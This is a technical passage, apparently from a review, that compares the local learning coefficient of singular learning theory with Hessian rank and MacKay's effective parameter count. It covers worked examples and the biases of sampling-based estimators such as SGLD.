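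The volumes are consistent with the LLC. In the cube where every variable lies between −1 and 1, x² is at most 10⁻⁸ on a slab that fills a ten-thousandth of the cube. The sum x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ is at most 10⁻⁸ only if all three variables lie within 0.01 of zero, so it meets this bound on less than a millionth of the cube.

The Hessian rank can also differ between points that have the same LLC. In the two-weight network with target slope 0, the LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 0) and the origin, which is the highest value the codimension bound allows, but the rank is 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at the origin.

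A small LLC therefore guarantees a small rank, but a small rank does not guarantee a small LLC.

### Three minima of a linear network

Muta and Imaizumi compare the coefficient with half the Hessian rank in reduced-rank regression, a linear network that maps an input x to UVx, where V and U are the weight matrices of its two layers. Their example has 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, and therefore 26 weights. One hidden unit is enough to represent the target, which copies the first input to the first output and sets the other nine outputs to zero.

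The comparison uses three settings of the weights that fit the target exactly. In all three, the first hidden unit passes the first input to the first output. The settings differ only in the second unit, which contributes nothing to the output as long as either its incoming or its outgoing weights are all zero.

| Second unit's incoming weights | Second unit's outgoing weights | Hessian rank | 2λ | LLC |
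|---|---|---|---|---|
| all zero | one non-zero | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| one non-zero | all zero | 21 | 21 | 10.5 |
| all zero | all zero | 12 | 14 | 7 |

Small changes δU and δV in the weights change the 10 × 3 matrix UV by δU·V + U·δV to first order. Because the fit is exact, the excess loss depends on the squared size of this change, so the Hessian rank is the number of entries of UV that first-order changes can alter independently. When all the second unit's weights are zero, δU can alter the ten entries of the first column and δV can alter the three entries of the first row. The column and row share one entry, so the rank is 12.

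If the second unit has a non-zero outgoing weight to the second output, δV can also alter the rest of the second row, which adds 2 entries. If it instead has a non-zero incoming weight from the second input, δU can alter the rest of the second column, which adds 9 entries.

When both sets of weights are zero, the calculation needs the splitting lemma. Let a be the second unit's nine outgoing weights to outputs other than the first, and b its two incoming weights from inputs other than the first. After splitting off 12 squares, Muta and Imaizumi obtain a remainder that behaves like |a|²|b|². The remainder has no quadratic part because a and b must both be non-zero to raise the loss.

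*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* also states that when two functions depend on separate variables, the exponent of their product is the smaller of their two exponents. The exponent is 9/2 for |a|² and 1 for |b|², so the remainder contributes 1 and the LLC is 6 + 1 = 7.

Two sheets of minima, a = 0 and b = 0, cross at this setting. Near the crossing, most of the low-loss volume lies around the sheet b = 0, which has fewer directions leading off it, so the LLC at the crossing is the same as on that sheet. The Hessian rank at the crossing is lower than on either sheet, so comparing these solutions by rank would wrongly identify the one at the crossing as the simplest.

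### Numerical tests of the inequality

Muta and Imaizumi also computed the Hessian eigenvalues of their linear models numerically, and the inequality held at every setting they tried. In their three-layer linear network, the Hessian ranks were 2, 3 and 5, exactly twice the LLCs. In reduced-rank regression, the two sides of the inequality differed only at the crossing. Since the theorem already has a proof, these results are mainly a check on the calculations.

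For non-linear networks, they had to estimate the LLC by sampling. The networks had three inputs, one output, and either one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units or five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. The target was always zero. For each network, they built five weight settings that output exactly zero. In each setting, they gave some units in the last hidden layer zero incoming weights and the rest zero outgoing weights, then drew the remaining weights at random.

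With GELU activations, which are analytic, the number of large eigenvalues was roughly at most twice the estimated LLC. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns the exact LLC and rank, whereas the experiment used a noisy estimate of the LLC and a spectrum that declined gradually, with no clear cutoff for counting large eigenvalues.

The LLC of the single-layer networks can be worked out by hand when all the outgoing weights are zero. Near that setting, the excess loss is a quadratic form in those weights. If the hidden units compute linearly independent functions, the Hessian rank equals the number of hidden units and the LLC is half that number. Some eigenvalues can still be tiny, because linearly independent functions can be nearly dependent.

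The theorem does not cover ReLU activations, which are not analytic, and the results with them did not clearly support the inequality. In four of the five settings, at least one unit has zero incoming weights, so its input is exactly zero. ReLU has a corner at zero, and the second derivatives that make up the Hessian may not exist there. The experiment therefore does not establish how the LLC and the rank are related in trained ReLU networks, whose units rarely all receive zero input.

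### Surplus units in non-linear networks

Unused hidden units also make the LLC differ from half the Hessian rank in non-linear networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, considers networks with N inputs, one hidden layer of H units and M outputs. The data come from a smaller network of the same type with H* hidden units, and the activation function is analytic and zero at zero. At one solution, H* units copy the true ones, and all the weights into and out of the other H − H* units are zero. If the activation function is not a polynomial, the Hessian rank there is typically (M + N)H*, so the unused units add nothing to it.

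Kurumadani's earlier formulas do not cover this solution, because they apply only where the minima form a smooth surface. As in the linear network, a surplus unit can have either non-zero incoming weights or non-zero outgoing weights without affecting the output, so several sheets of minima cross. Finding the global learning coefficient requires considering such crossings, because the LLC is often lowest there. Kurumadani notes that bounds from smooth points alone can be far above known global coefficients.

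His new bound depends on how the output of the surplus units varies with their weights. Suppose there is one input x, one output and the activation function tanh. A surplus unit with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a adds

a·tanh(bx) = abx − ab³x³/3 + ⋯

to the output. For the surplus units to cancel out, the sum of ab over all of them must be zero, and so must the sums of ab³, ab⁵ and so on. Kurumadani describes his bound on 2λ as a shopping problem. Each sum is an item whose price is the power of b in it. The budget is the number of surplus incoming weights, and the shopper buys the cheapest items first, with fractions allowed. The number of surplus outgoing weights is the most that the shopper can buy. Adding the number of items to the Hessian rank gives the bound.

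With four hidden units, of which the true network needs one, there are 8 weights and the Hessian rank is 2. A capacity of 3 holds all of the item of size 1 and two-thirds of the item of size 3, which adds 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 to the rank. This gives 2λ ≤ 2 + 5/3, so λ ≤ 11/6. Aoyagi had already found the exact values for networks with one input, and they agree with the bound. The LLC at this solution is therefore 11/6, nearly twice the value of 1 given by half the Hessian rank.

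In another solution, the three surplus units have the same incoming weight as the true unit and outgoing weights of zero. Its Hessian rank is also 2. The surplus units' terms now start at order 2, because a first-order change in a copied incoming weight has the same effect as a change that the true unit can make by itself. A term of order k requires k surplus units, so three units cover the order-2 term and a third of the order-3 term. Half of this count, 2/3, plus half the Hessian rank, 1, gives an LLC of 5/3, which is also the global learning coefficient. The two solutions compute the same function and have the same Hessian rank, but their LLCs differ. With more than nine surplus units, the solution with all surplus weights at zero has the smaller bound instead.

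In general the rule gives only an upper bound, because the LLC is a minimum over coordinate patches and Kurumadani's proof follows only one of them. For networks with several inputs, the patches he leaves out can have lower exponents. For example, in a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a target of zero, the rule gives d²/2 when all the weights are zero, while the true value is 3d²/8 for even d. The general bound, a quarter of the sum of the number of weights and the Hessian rank, is also d²/2 here, since the network has 2d² weights and the rank is zero.

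### How much the gap matters in practice

These examples rely on exact ranks, which nobody can compute for a large trained network. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) estimates the Hessian rank of VGG-16, a large image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates the eigenvalue distribution without finding every eigenvalue. The algorithm does not return exact zeros, so the paper treats the smallest approximate eigenvalue as zero. The measured rank mostly stayed below a theoretical limit that grows with the number of neurons. It exceeded the limit when another approximate eigenvalue was very close to the smallest one, so the result depended on which near-zero values counted as zero.

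*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) reports that many tiny eigenvalues inflate rank measurements in non-linear networks. It also proves that, in a network with one hidden layer, a number of directions proportional to the layer's size are exactly flat at a minimum. Many other directions may be nearly flat, and a rank calculation counts each as either fully curved or not curved at all.

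Muta and Imaizumi suggest using twice the LLC to decide how many Hessian eigenvalues to keep. Since 2λ is at least the rank, the eigenvalues beyond that number must be zero. This is guaranteed only for the exact LLC, and an estimate can be too low. Even the exact LLC gives only an upper limit on the rank, and at the crossing in reduced-rank regression, using it would keep two zero eigenvalues.

A measured rank alone also leaves the LLC largely undetermined. If the roughly 900 strongly curved directions in Kühn and Rosenow's network of 410,880 weights were its exact rank, and the network were analytic, the general bounds would place its LLC anywhere between 450 and about 103,000. Narrowing that range would require knowing how the loss behaves along the remaining 409,980 directions, and the Hessian does not contain that information.

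The exact LLC is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. In the reduced-rank example, if the second hidden unit has an incoming weight of 0.01 from the second input and its outgoing weights stay at zero, the exact rank is 21 and the LLC is 10.5, as they would be for any non-zero value of that incoming weight. But nine of the eigenvalues are only 0.0002, so a cut-off of 0.001 would reduce the measured rank to 12. Raising one of the corresponding outgoing weights from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.000001 to the loss, which is too little to detect with 60,000 examples.

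The minimum with an LLC of 7 is only 0.01 away, so the ball's radius must be less than 0.01 to give an LLC of 10.5. At a solution like this, the measured LLC depends on the radius much as a measured rank depends on the cut-off.

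## What an estimated coefficient reports

The LLC that a paper reports for a trained network is usually an average of losses. A sampling program makes random changes to the trained weights w*, records the training loss at each new setting w and averages the results. Lau and colleagues turn this average into an estimate with the formula

λ̂(w*) = nβ [E Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)].

The expectation E is over random settings w whose probability density is proportional to

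exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The first term favours settings with low training loss. The second is a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w*, which replaces the ball in the definition. A smaller inverse temperature β lets the sampler visit settings with higher loss. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n. Watanabe had proved that at this temperature the average of nLₙ(w) matches the free energy up to the log n term, so subtracting nLₙ(w*) and dividing by log n gives the coefficient.

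The usual sampler is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step it moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples and slightly towards w*, then adds Gaussian noise.

With 60,000 examples, nβ is about 5,450. An estimated LLC of 100 then means that the training loss at the sampled settings was on average 0.018 higher than at w*.

### From an average loss to an exponent

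A loss with one weight, K = w^(2k), shows why this average gives the exponent. Write t for nβ and suppose that the pull is negligible. The density is then proportional to exp(−tw^(2k)), and substituting w = t^(−1/(2k))s shows that its integral is

Z(t) = C · t^(−1/(2k)),

where C does not depend on t. The average of K is minus the derivative of log Z(t), which is 1/(2kt). Multiplying by t gives 1/(2k), the same as the volume exponent, because w^(2k) ≤ ε on an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/(2k)).

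A quadratic direction therefore contributes 1/2 to the estimate and a quartic one contributes 1/4, however steep either is. If the loss is a sum of such terms in separate weights, the contributions add. Physicists call this result equipartition. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, note that if the loss is treated as the energy of a physical system, the learning coefficient is the system's specific heat at low temperature.

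A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to the estimated coefficient. The pull keeps such a weight within a distance of about 1/√γ, whereas without the pull it would drift indefinitely.

If the pull is too strong, the estimate no longer reflects the shape of the loss. For K = w⁴ and a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, and the loss alone keeps w within about 0.06 of zero. Adding a pull of strength 1 makes almost no difference. A pull of strength 10,000 keeps w within about 0.01, where the loss is negligible, and the contribution to the estimate falls from 0.25 to about 0.002. Lau and colleagues recommend a strength γ between 1 and 10.

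### Tests on deep linear networks

The main check on the estimator uses deep linear networks, because Aoyagi published a formula for their global learning coefficient in 2024. Furman and Lau compared the formula's values with estimates for more than 500 random networks, ranging from about a thousand to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues report the same experiment.

For each network, they drew the number of layers and their widths at random. The largest networks had up to 40 hidden layers and widths between 500 and 3,000. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution and, with probability one half, gave each weight matrix a random rank. They used the network to label its own training data, without noise. They then ran SGLD from the same weights for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and used the last tenth of those steps.

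Both papers conclude that the estimates are accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. They plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each range of network sizes but do not report an average. The estimates remained accurate when a network was first trained by gradient descent and samples were then drawn around the trained weights.

However, the comparison was between an estimate at a single parameter and a global coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at that parameter (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). If the LLC there was higher than the global coefficient, an estimate that matched the formula was too low. The labels also had no noise, so the training loss and the population loss had the same perfect minima, which is rarely true of real data.

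Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark that removes the first problem. They used linear networks whose layers all have the same width, and calculated the exact LLC at each parameter from the ranks of the products of consecutive weight matrices. They could test networks with up to 100 million weights at the most degenerate solutions, where the LLC equals the global coefficient, but the calculation was feasible only up to about 10,000 weights at randomly chosen solutions.

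SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at the randomly chosen solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. Increasing the step size did not help much and caused more runs to fail numerically. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, overestimated the LLC at randomly chosen solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. In larger networks, which they could test only at the most degenerate solutions, these variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD and their estimates varied less.

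There is no general proof that SGLD works here. The existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient exceeds that limit whenever N is greater than 1.

Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the LLC of a linear network is always half the local codimension of the set of minima, so the benchmark does not test cases like the two-coin model, where the LLC is lower than that.

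For non-linear networks, Furman and Lau could only compare one sampler with another. They estimated the LLC of a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units, using both SGLD and a slower method that computes gradients on the full dataset. The two estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using small batches did little harm. Both estimates could still differ from the true LLC, which is unknown for this network.

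### Why the estimate can differ from the exponent

The LLC is defined in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, but the sampler works at a tolerance of about λ log n/n. For example, in the reduced-rank network with an incoming weight of 0.01, a sampler run for long enough with 60,000 examples and γ = 1 would return about 7 instead of 10.5, because 7 is the value at the more degenerate minimum nearby.

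Multiplicity distorts the estimate, just as it distorts volumes at finite tolerances. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the estimate that perfect sampling would give for K = u²v², whose LLC at the origin is 1/2. With nβ = 10,000 and a pull of strength 0.25, the estimate is 0.43. The error shrinks so slowly that coming within 0.01 of the true value would require an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

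Replacing the ball with a Gaussian pull raises a theoretical problem, because the quantity being estimated may no longer be the LLC. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy with the pull has a log n term with its own coefficient, which they conjecture equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ. They leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work. Later papers still assume that the replacement is valid. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the pull departs from Watanabe's theory, which requires a bounded parameter space. Cai lists concentration near w* as an additional requirement.

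The equality cannot hold at every minimum if γ stays fixed as n grows. In the earlier example K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, the LLC is 1/2 at (1, 0) and 1/4 at the origin. A Gaussian centred on (1, 0) is small but positive at the origin, so with enough data most of the posterior mass is near the origin, and the coefficient is 1/4 for any fixed γ.

In practice, a sampler may stop long before it reaches another minimum. For the largest linear networks, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and 50,000 steps, each adding noise of variance 2 × 10⁻⁸. A weight with no effect on the loss would drift by only about 0.03, although it could spread to about 1 if only the pull limited it. The step size and the number of steps therefore determined how far the sampler explored, and γ hardly mattered. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open question what determines the region these samplers explore.

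Short runs make estimates too low. With the same settings and a million examples, a direction with curvature 0.001 would contribute only about 0.035 after 50,000 steps, instead of 1/2. Lau and colleagues advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and warn that the estimate can be significantly too low even if the loss is rising only slowly.

Large steps instead inflate the estimate. For K = u², Cai calculates that one step size raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.526, and that doubling the step size raises it to 0.556. The inflation is greater in steeper directions, and the sampler diverges if the step is too large.

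The estimate also depends on the starting point w*, and trained weights are usually not at a minimum of the population loss. The effect can be small if w* is an exact minimum of the training loss. For example, in a regular model that contains the true distribution, moving w* from the population minimum to the training minimum raises the expected estimate by a fraction of about 1/log n, or roughly 9% with 60,000 examples.

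If training stops where the loss still has a slope, the error can be much larger. The sampler finds settings with a lower loss than w*, so the estimate can be negative. Cai calculates that if the loss is exactly linear near w*, with gradient g, the estimate is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. With 60,000 examples and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.001 is enough to give an estimate of −30.

A negative estimate shows that something is wrong, but a small slope can also lower an estimate while leaving it positive, which is harder to notice. To prevent negative estimates, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps or shorter runs, which can leave the region underexplored, or a stronger pull, which can hide the shape of the loss.

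For networks with non-analytic activations such as ReLU, the formula returns a number whether or not a volume exponent exists.

### Absolute values and rankings

Because of these errors, a single estimate from a non-linear network is hard to interpret. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Barajas-Solano (2026) trained a network with 20,601 weights to solve a heat equation. The estimated LLC settled at about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random initialization tested. Barajas-Solano concludes that the solutions lie in a very flat region, and that a regular model of the same complexity would have only on the order of ten parameters.

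The estimate depends on an assumed noise level σ, because the loss is the squared error in satisfying the equation, divided by 2σ². Barajas-Solano used σ = 1 and 256 evaluation points. With those values, an estimate of 9.5 means that the sampled networks had a mean squared error about 0.4 higher than that of the trained network, whose error was about 0.00002. The estimate therefore mostly describes networks that solve the equation far less well than the trained one. Reducing σ to 0.1 raised the estimates slightly, and at 0.01 they were often negative.

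Comparisons between estimates are safer when the sampler settings stay the same. In experiments with the image network ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used the same settings within each set of training runs, removed the few negative or divergent results, and compared only relative values.

Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often two estimates were in the same order as the true LLCs. For larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did better than the other samplers over a wider range of step sizes. They also began to rank networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This supports using rankings, but the networks varied in width by a factor of four or more, which makes them easier to rank than two similar checkpoints of one network.

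Even when the estimates rank two solutions correctly, the estimated difference between them may be the wrong size. SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions, and the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at less degenerate ones. Either error exaggerates the difference between one of the most degenerate solutions and a less degenerate solution of the same network.

A badly chosen step size is also easier to notice with some samplers than with others. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated LLCs for parts of a small language model during training. RMSPropSGLD gave consistent results but failed outright when the step was too large. SGLD was inconsistent and could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland had no true values for this model, so the test measured only consistency.

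Cai's experiments show that a ranking can depend on the formula used for the estimate. One alternative formula replaces the average loss with the variance of the loss across the sampled settings. Multiplied by (nβ)², this variance also converges to the learning coefficient under suitable conditions, and it does not require the loss at w*. However, evaluating the loss on small batches adds noise, which inflates the variance. Cai evaluates each setting on several independent batches, estimates the noise variance from the differences between batches, and subtracts it. In a test on K = u² with artificial noise, where the true LLC is 0.5, the uncorrected estimate was 6.8 and the corrected estimate was 0.58.

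Cai then applied several formulas to five networks as they trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Quantity estimated | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, relative to the loss at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss, relative to the lowest loss sampled | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
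| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The usual estimate, in the first row, rises between epochs 40 and 100, as does the corrected variance. The values in the other two rows fall. At epoch 40, batch noise accounts for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Correcting the variance changes the later checkpoint from appearing simpler to appearing more complex in all five networks.

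The strength of the pull also affected the comparison. With the weakest of four settings, even the uncorrected variance rose between epochs 40 and 100. The corrected variance fell early in training and rose later in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and setting. Cai nevertheless treats the corrected variance as a measurement at a chosen scale and does not equate it with the LLC, partly because a checkpoint from the middle of training may not be near a minimum.

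## Effective parameter counts from the Hessian spectrum

Hessian rank counts an eigenvalue of 0.0002 the same as an eigenvalue of 2. In 1992 the physicist David MacKay applied to neural networks a count that gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how tightly the data constrain the parameters along it. On a quadratic loss, the LLC estimator returns exactly half of a count of this kind. The estimate and half the count differ when the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic in some directions.

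### MacKay's count

Suppose that the prior over the weights is Gaussian with precision α, which means a variance of 1/α in every direction. Approximate the average training loss near a minimum by a quadratic, and let hᵢ be the eigenvalues of its Hessian. After n examples, the posterior precision along the i-th eigenvector is nhᵢ + α. The data have therefore reduced the variance in that direction from 1/α to 1/(nhᵢ + α). MacKay's count adds up the fraction of the variance that the data remove:

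N(α) = Σ nhᵢ/(nhᵢ + α).

Many papers absorb n into the Hessian and write the terms as hᵢ/(hᵢ + α).

A strongly curved direction counts as almost one parameter, and a flat direction counts as zero. The count for a direction in between depends on α. With 10,000 examples, an eigenvalue of 0.01 contributes 0.99 if α is 1, 0.5 if α is 100, and 0.01 if α is 10,000.

As α goes to zero, the count approaches the rank. Sun and Nielsen (2021), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, define the local dimensionality of a network at a parameter as the rank of its Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian at a minimum where the model matches the true distribution. This definition doesn't depend on α, but, as they point out, a very small eigenvalue then counts as much as a large one. For a network with m outputs, the rank measured on n examples is at most mn, so a network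 with a million weights and ten outputs cannot show a rank above 10,000 on 1,000 examples.

### Effective dimensionality in deep networks

In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020), Maddox, Benton and Wilson revived MacKay's count for modern networks under the name effective dimensionality. They prove that in a Bayesian linear model with k parameters and n < k examples, the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior in k − n directions. MacKay's count is then at most n, however large k is.

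Their evidence for deep networks is experimental. They trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. They then moved its parameters within the 500 flattest directions by a distance of about 10, half the length of the whole parameter vector, and every point kept its label. Moving the parameters only 0.1 in the three most curved directions changed the decision boundary substantially.

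Maddox and colleagues also used the count to study double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and falls again as a network gets wider. Among ResNet18 networks of different widths with a training loss below 0.1 on the image dataset CIFAR-100, the count correlated with the test loss at 0.94. They restricted the comparison to networks that fit the training data well because a network that has learned nothing can also have a low count.

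This experiment used only 100 eigenvalues, found with the Lanczos algorithm. Each contributes less than 1, so the effective parameter count could not exceed 100 for any network. The stated justification is that most of the other eigenvalues are close to zero and add little. However, a hundred thousand neglected directions contributing 0.001 each would add another 100. The reported numbers can still rank networks, but they may be far below the full count.

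### Soft rank and the generalization gap

A network's generalization gap is its population loss minus its training loss. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that a similar count predicts this gap when training uses weight decay, a penalty of (δ/2)|w|² added to the average loss. They define the soft rank of the Hessian as

Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + δ).

This is MacKay's count with α = nδ, so the training procedure itself supplies the scale.

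The argument starts from a classical large-sample result that the expected gap is approximately 1/n times the trace of C(H + δI)⁻¹, where n is the number of training examples, H is the Hessian, I is the identity matrix and C is the covariance of the gradients from individual examples. If C equals H, the trace is the soft rank. A soft rank of 100 and 10,000 training examples would then give an expected gap of about 0.01.

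C equals H if two conditions hold. The network must be calibrated, so that, for example, predictions to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Its errors and its confidence must also be uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of its output with respect to the weights. Shoham and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the soft rank divided by n is an upper bound on the expected gap for large n. If the best weights also stay bounded as δ shrinks, the bound is exact up to a term of order δ.

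Networks that overfit are usually not calibrated. For uncalibrated networks, Shoham and colleagues obtain the gap by multiplying the soft rank by the ratio of the network's squared error to its average uncertainty. This ratio can't be estimated from the training data. A network that has memorized its training set makes almost no errors there, so the ratio is close to zero, but on new data the same network may make large errors with low uncertainty, which makes the ratio large.

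They tested small networks of three architectures on three image datasets, with images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and used the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The soft rank on the training data had a τ of 0.84 with the generalization gap, so it ordered about 92% of pairs correctly. The trace of the matrix had a τ of 0.28, and its largest eigenvalue had a τ of 0.08.

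Some of this advantage may come from δ rather than from the eigenvalues. The experiment varied the weight decay by a factor of ten million, and weight decay affects how much a network overfits. Unlike the trace and the largest eigenvalue, the soft rank contains δ. Another measure that contains δ, based on a log determinant, scored 0.82. A test at fixed weight decay would separate the influence of δ from that of the eigenvalues.

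### The LLC estimator on a quadratic loss

The estimator of Lau and colleagues is nβ times the average rise in loss around w*, with β = 1/log n. For a quadratic loss this average has an exact formula. Put w* at the origin, choose coordinates along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and let

K = ½ Σ hᵢwᵢ².

If the training loss has this shape, the sampler's density is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβhᵢ + γ)wᵢ²),

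where γ is the strength of the pull towards w*. This is a Gaussian in which each coordinate is independent and has variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average of K is therefore ½ Σ hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ).

This is half of MacKay's count with α = γ and n replaced by nβ. The pull replaces the prior, and the higher sampling temperature reduces the effective size of the dataset by a factor of log n.

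For example, a model with four weights might have Hessian eigenvalues of 10, 1, 0.01 and 0. If the loss is exactly quadratic in the first three eigendirections and constant in the fourth, the LLC is 1.5, half the Hessian's rank. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086, and perfect sampling would give the following contributions to the estimate.

| Eigenvalue | Contribution with γ = 100 | Contribution with γ = 1 | Contribution to the LLC |
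|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.5 |

With the stronger pull, the estimate is 1.00 because the direction with eigenvalue 0.01 contributes very little. A direction contributes half of its full amount when its eigenvalue equals γ/(nβ), which is 0.092 for γ = 100 and 0.00092 for γ = 1. More data lowers this threshold, so with a million examples and γ = 100, the estimate would be 1.44.

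Without a pull toward the starting point, every curved direction would eventually contribute exactly ½ to the estimate, so doubling it would give the Hessian's rank. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (Bar, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to measure rank without computing eigenvalues. The method starts at a minimum, runs gradient descent with added noise of variance σ² per unit of time, and multiplies the average rise in loss by 4/σ². Apart from having no pull, this is twice the LLC estimator with nβ = 2/σ², although the paper does not discuss the LLC.

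The tests used linear networks with five layers of equal width and between 320 and 327,680 weights. The Hessian's true rank ranged from 64 to 65,536, and the method's typical error was between 0.3% and 6.9%. An established method that estimates the distribution of eigenvalues had errors of 12% to 19%, because it needs a threshold for deciding which eigenvalues are zero. The targets were random square matrices, which are almost certainly invertible. Every minimum is then minimally singular and its LLC is exactly half the rank, so an LLC calculated from the estimated rank has the same percentage error.

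Without the pull, the result still depends on a scale, the running time. Bar and colleagues show that after time t, a direction with eigenvalue h makes a fraction 1 − exp(−2ht) of its full contribution. Their runs on linear networks took 15,000 steps of size 0.0001, so t ended at 1.5. A direction with eigenvalue 0.1 would have reached only 26% of its full contribution by then. Running for longer would include flatter directions, just as weakening the pull does.

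### Directions with no second derivative

All of these formulas assume a quadratic loss. Suppose instead that

K = ½w₁² + w₂⁴.

At the minimum the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so half of MacKay's count is below ½ whatever α is. The LLC is ¾, because the quartic direction adds ¼. The estimator can detect this contribution because it measures the loss itself away from the minimum. With 10,000 examples and γ = 1, perfect sampling gives about 0.75, compared with 0.50 for half of MacKay's count at the same scale. With γ = 100 these fall to 0.56 and 0.46, because the stronger pull removes most of the quartic direction's contribution.

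On this loss, the procedure that Bar and colleagues use to measure rank would return 1.5, although the true rank is 1. Their theory uses a quadratic approximation of the loss, but their experiments measure the actual loss. They estimated a rank of 133 for an image-denoising network with 753 weights. They could not check this against an exact rank, because rounding errors turn zero eigenvalues into small non-zero ones. However, the 133 largest eigenvalues made up more than 98.5% of the Hessian's trace. If the network has quartic directions, its true rank could be lower than 133, and the estimate would be closer to twice the LLC.

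At an exact minimum of the population loss, with hᵢ the eigenvalues of its Hessian, the rank bound that Muta and Imaizumi prove puts the quantities in a fixed order:

N(α) ≤ Hessian rank ≤ 2λ(w*).

Measurements on real networks need not follow this order. In the example with four weights, MacKay's count with α = 1 is 2.99. Half of that is about 1.5, well above the LLC estimate of 1.00 with γ = 100. The two calculations use different scales here.

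Computing the Hessian slightly away from the minimum can also reverse the order of the effective parameter count and 2λ. At w₂ = 0.1, the second derivative of w₂⁴ is 0.12. With 10,000 examples and α = 1, the w₂ direction then counts as 0.999 of a parameter, although it contributes only ½ to 2λ. The excess loss at this point is only 0.0001, so training could easily stop there.

### Scale and cost

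The LLC doesn't depend on a scale, but its estimate and MacKay's count both do. MacKay's α can be justified independently, as in the soft rank, where it comes from the weight decay used in training, but the pull toward the trained weights in the LLC estimator has no such justification.

The dependence on a scale is an advantage for some purposes. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.000001 adds ½ to the LLC, like any other quadratic direction. With 10,000 examples and α = 1, it adds only 0.01 to MacKay's count, because a dataset of that size barely constrains it. MacKay's count therefore measures more directly how many directions a particular dataset determines. The LLC describes the limit of unlimited data, which may be far from the conditions under which the network was trained.

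Spectral counts take little compute when a few large eigenvalues dominate them, as Maddox and colleagues assume. Otherwise, one has to approximate the whole matrix. Shoham and colleagues try KFAC, an approximation that treats the network's layers separately and compresses each layer's block. The soft rank computed with KFAC had a τ of 0.78 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.84 for the full matrix. Ignoring the interactions between blocks can only raise the soft rank, so this step does not make a network look simpler than it is. Sampling avoids the matrix but requires long runs and careful tuning.

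### Comparisons on trained networks

No published experiment seems to measure both the LLC and MacKay's count on the same trained networks. Muta and Imaizumi come closest by comparing large eigenvalues with estimated LLCs, but they constructed their networks' weights instead of training them. A useful comparison would need matching scales, with α = γ and nβ in place of n. On a quadratic loss, twice the estimated LLC would then equal the count, apart from sampling error. If it exceeded the count by more than that error, the loss would not be quadratic over the region sampled, though quartic directions are only one possible cause.

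A related comparison involves learning capacity, a quantity that LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, defined by analogy with heat capacity. If U(n) is the average test loss after n examples, the learning capacity is

C(n) = −n² dU/dn.

In singular learning theory, the expected test loss of Bayesian prediction differs from its limit by approximately λ/n for large n, where λ is the global learning coefficient. Substituting this into the definition of the learning capacity C gives C = λ. For a quadratic loss at finite n, with a Gaussian prior centred on the minimum, the learning capacity is half the sum of the squared fractions in MacKay's count, so partly determined directions get even less weight than in that count.

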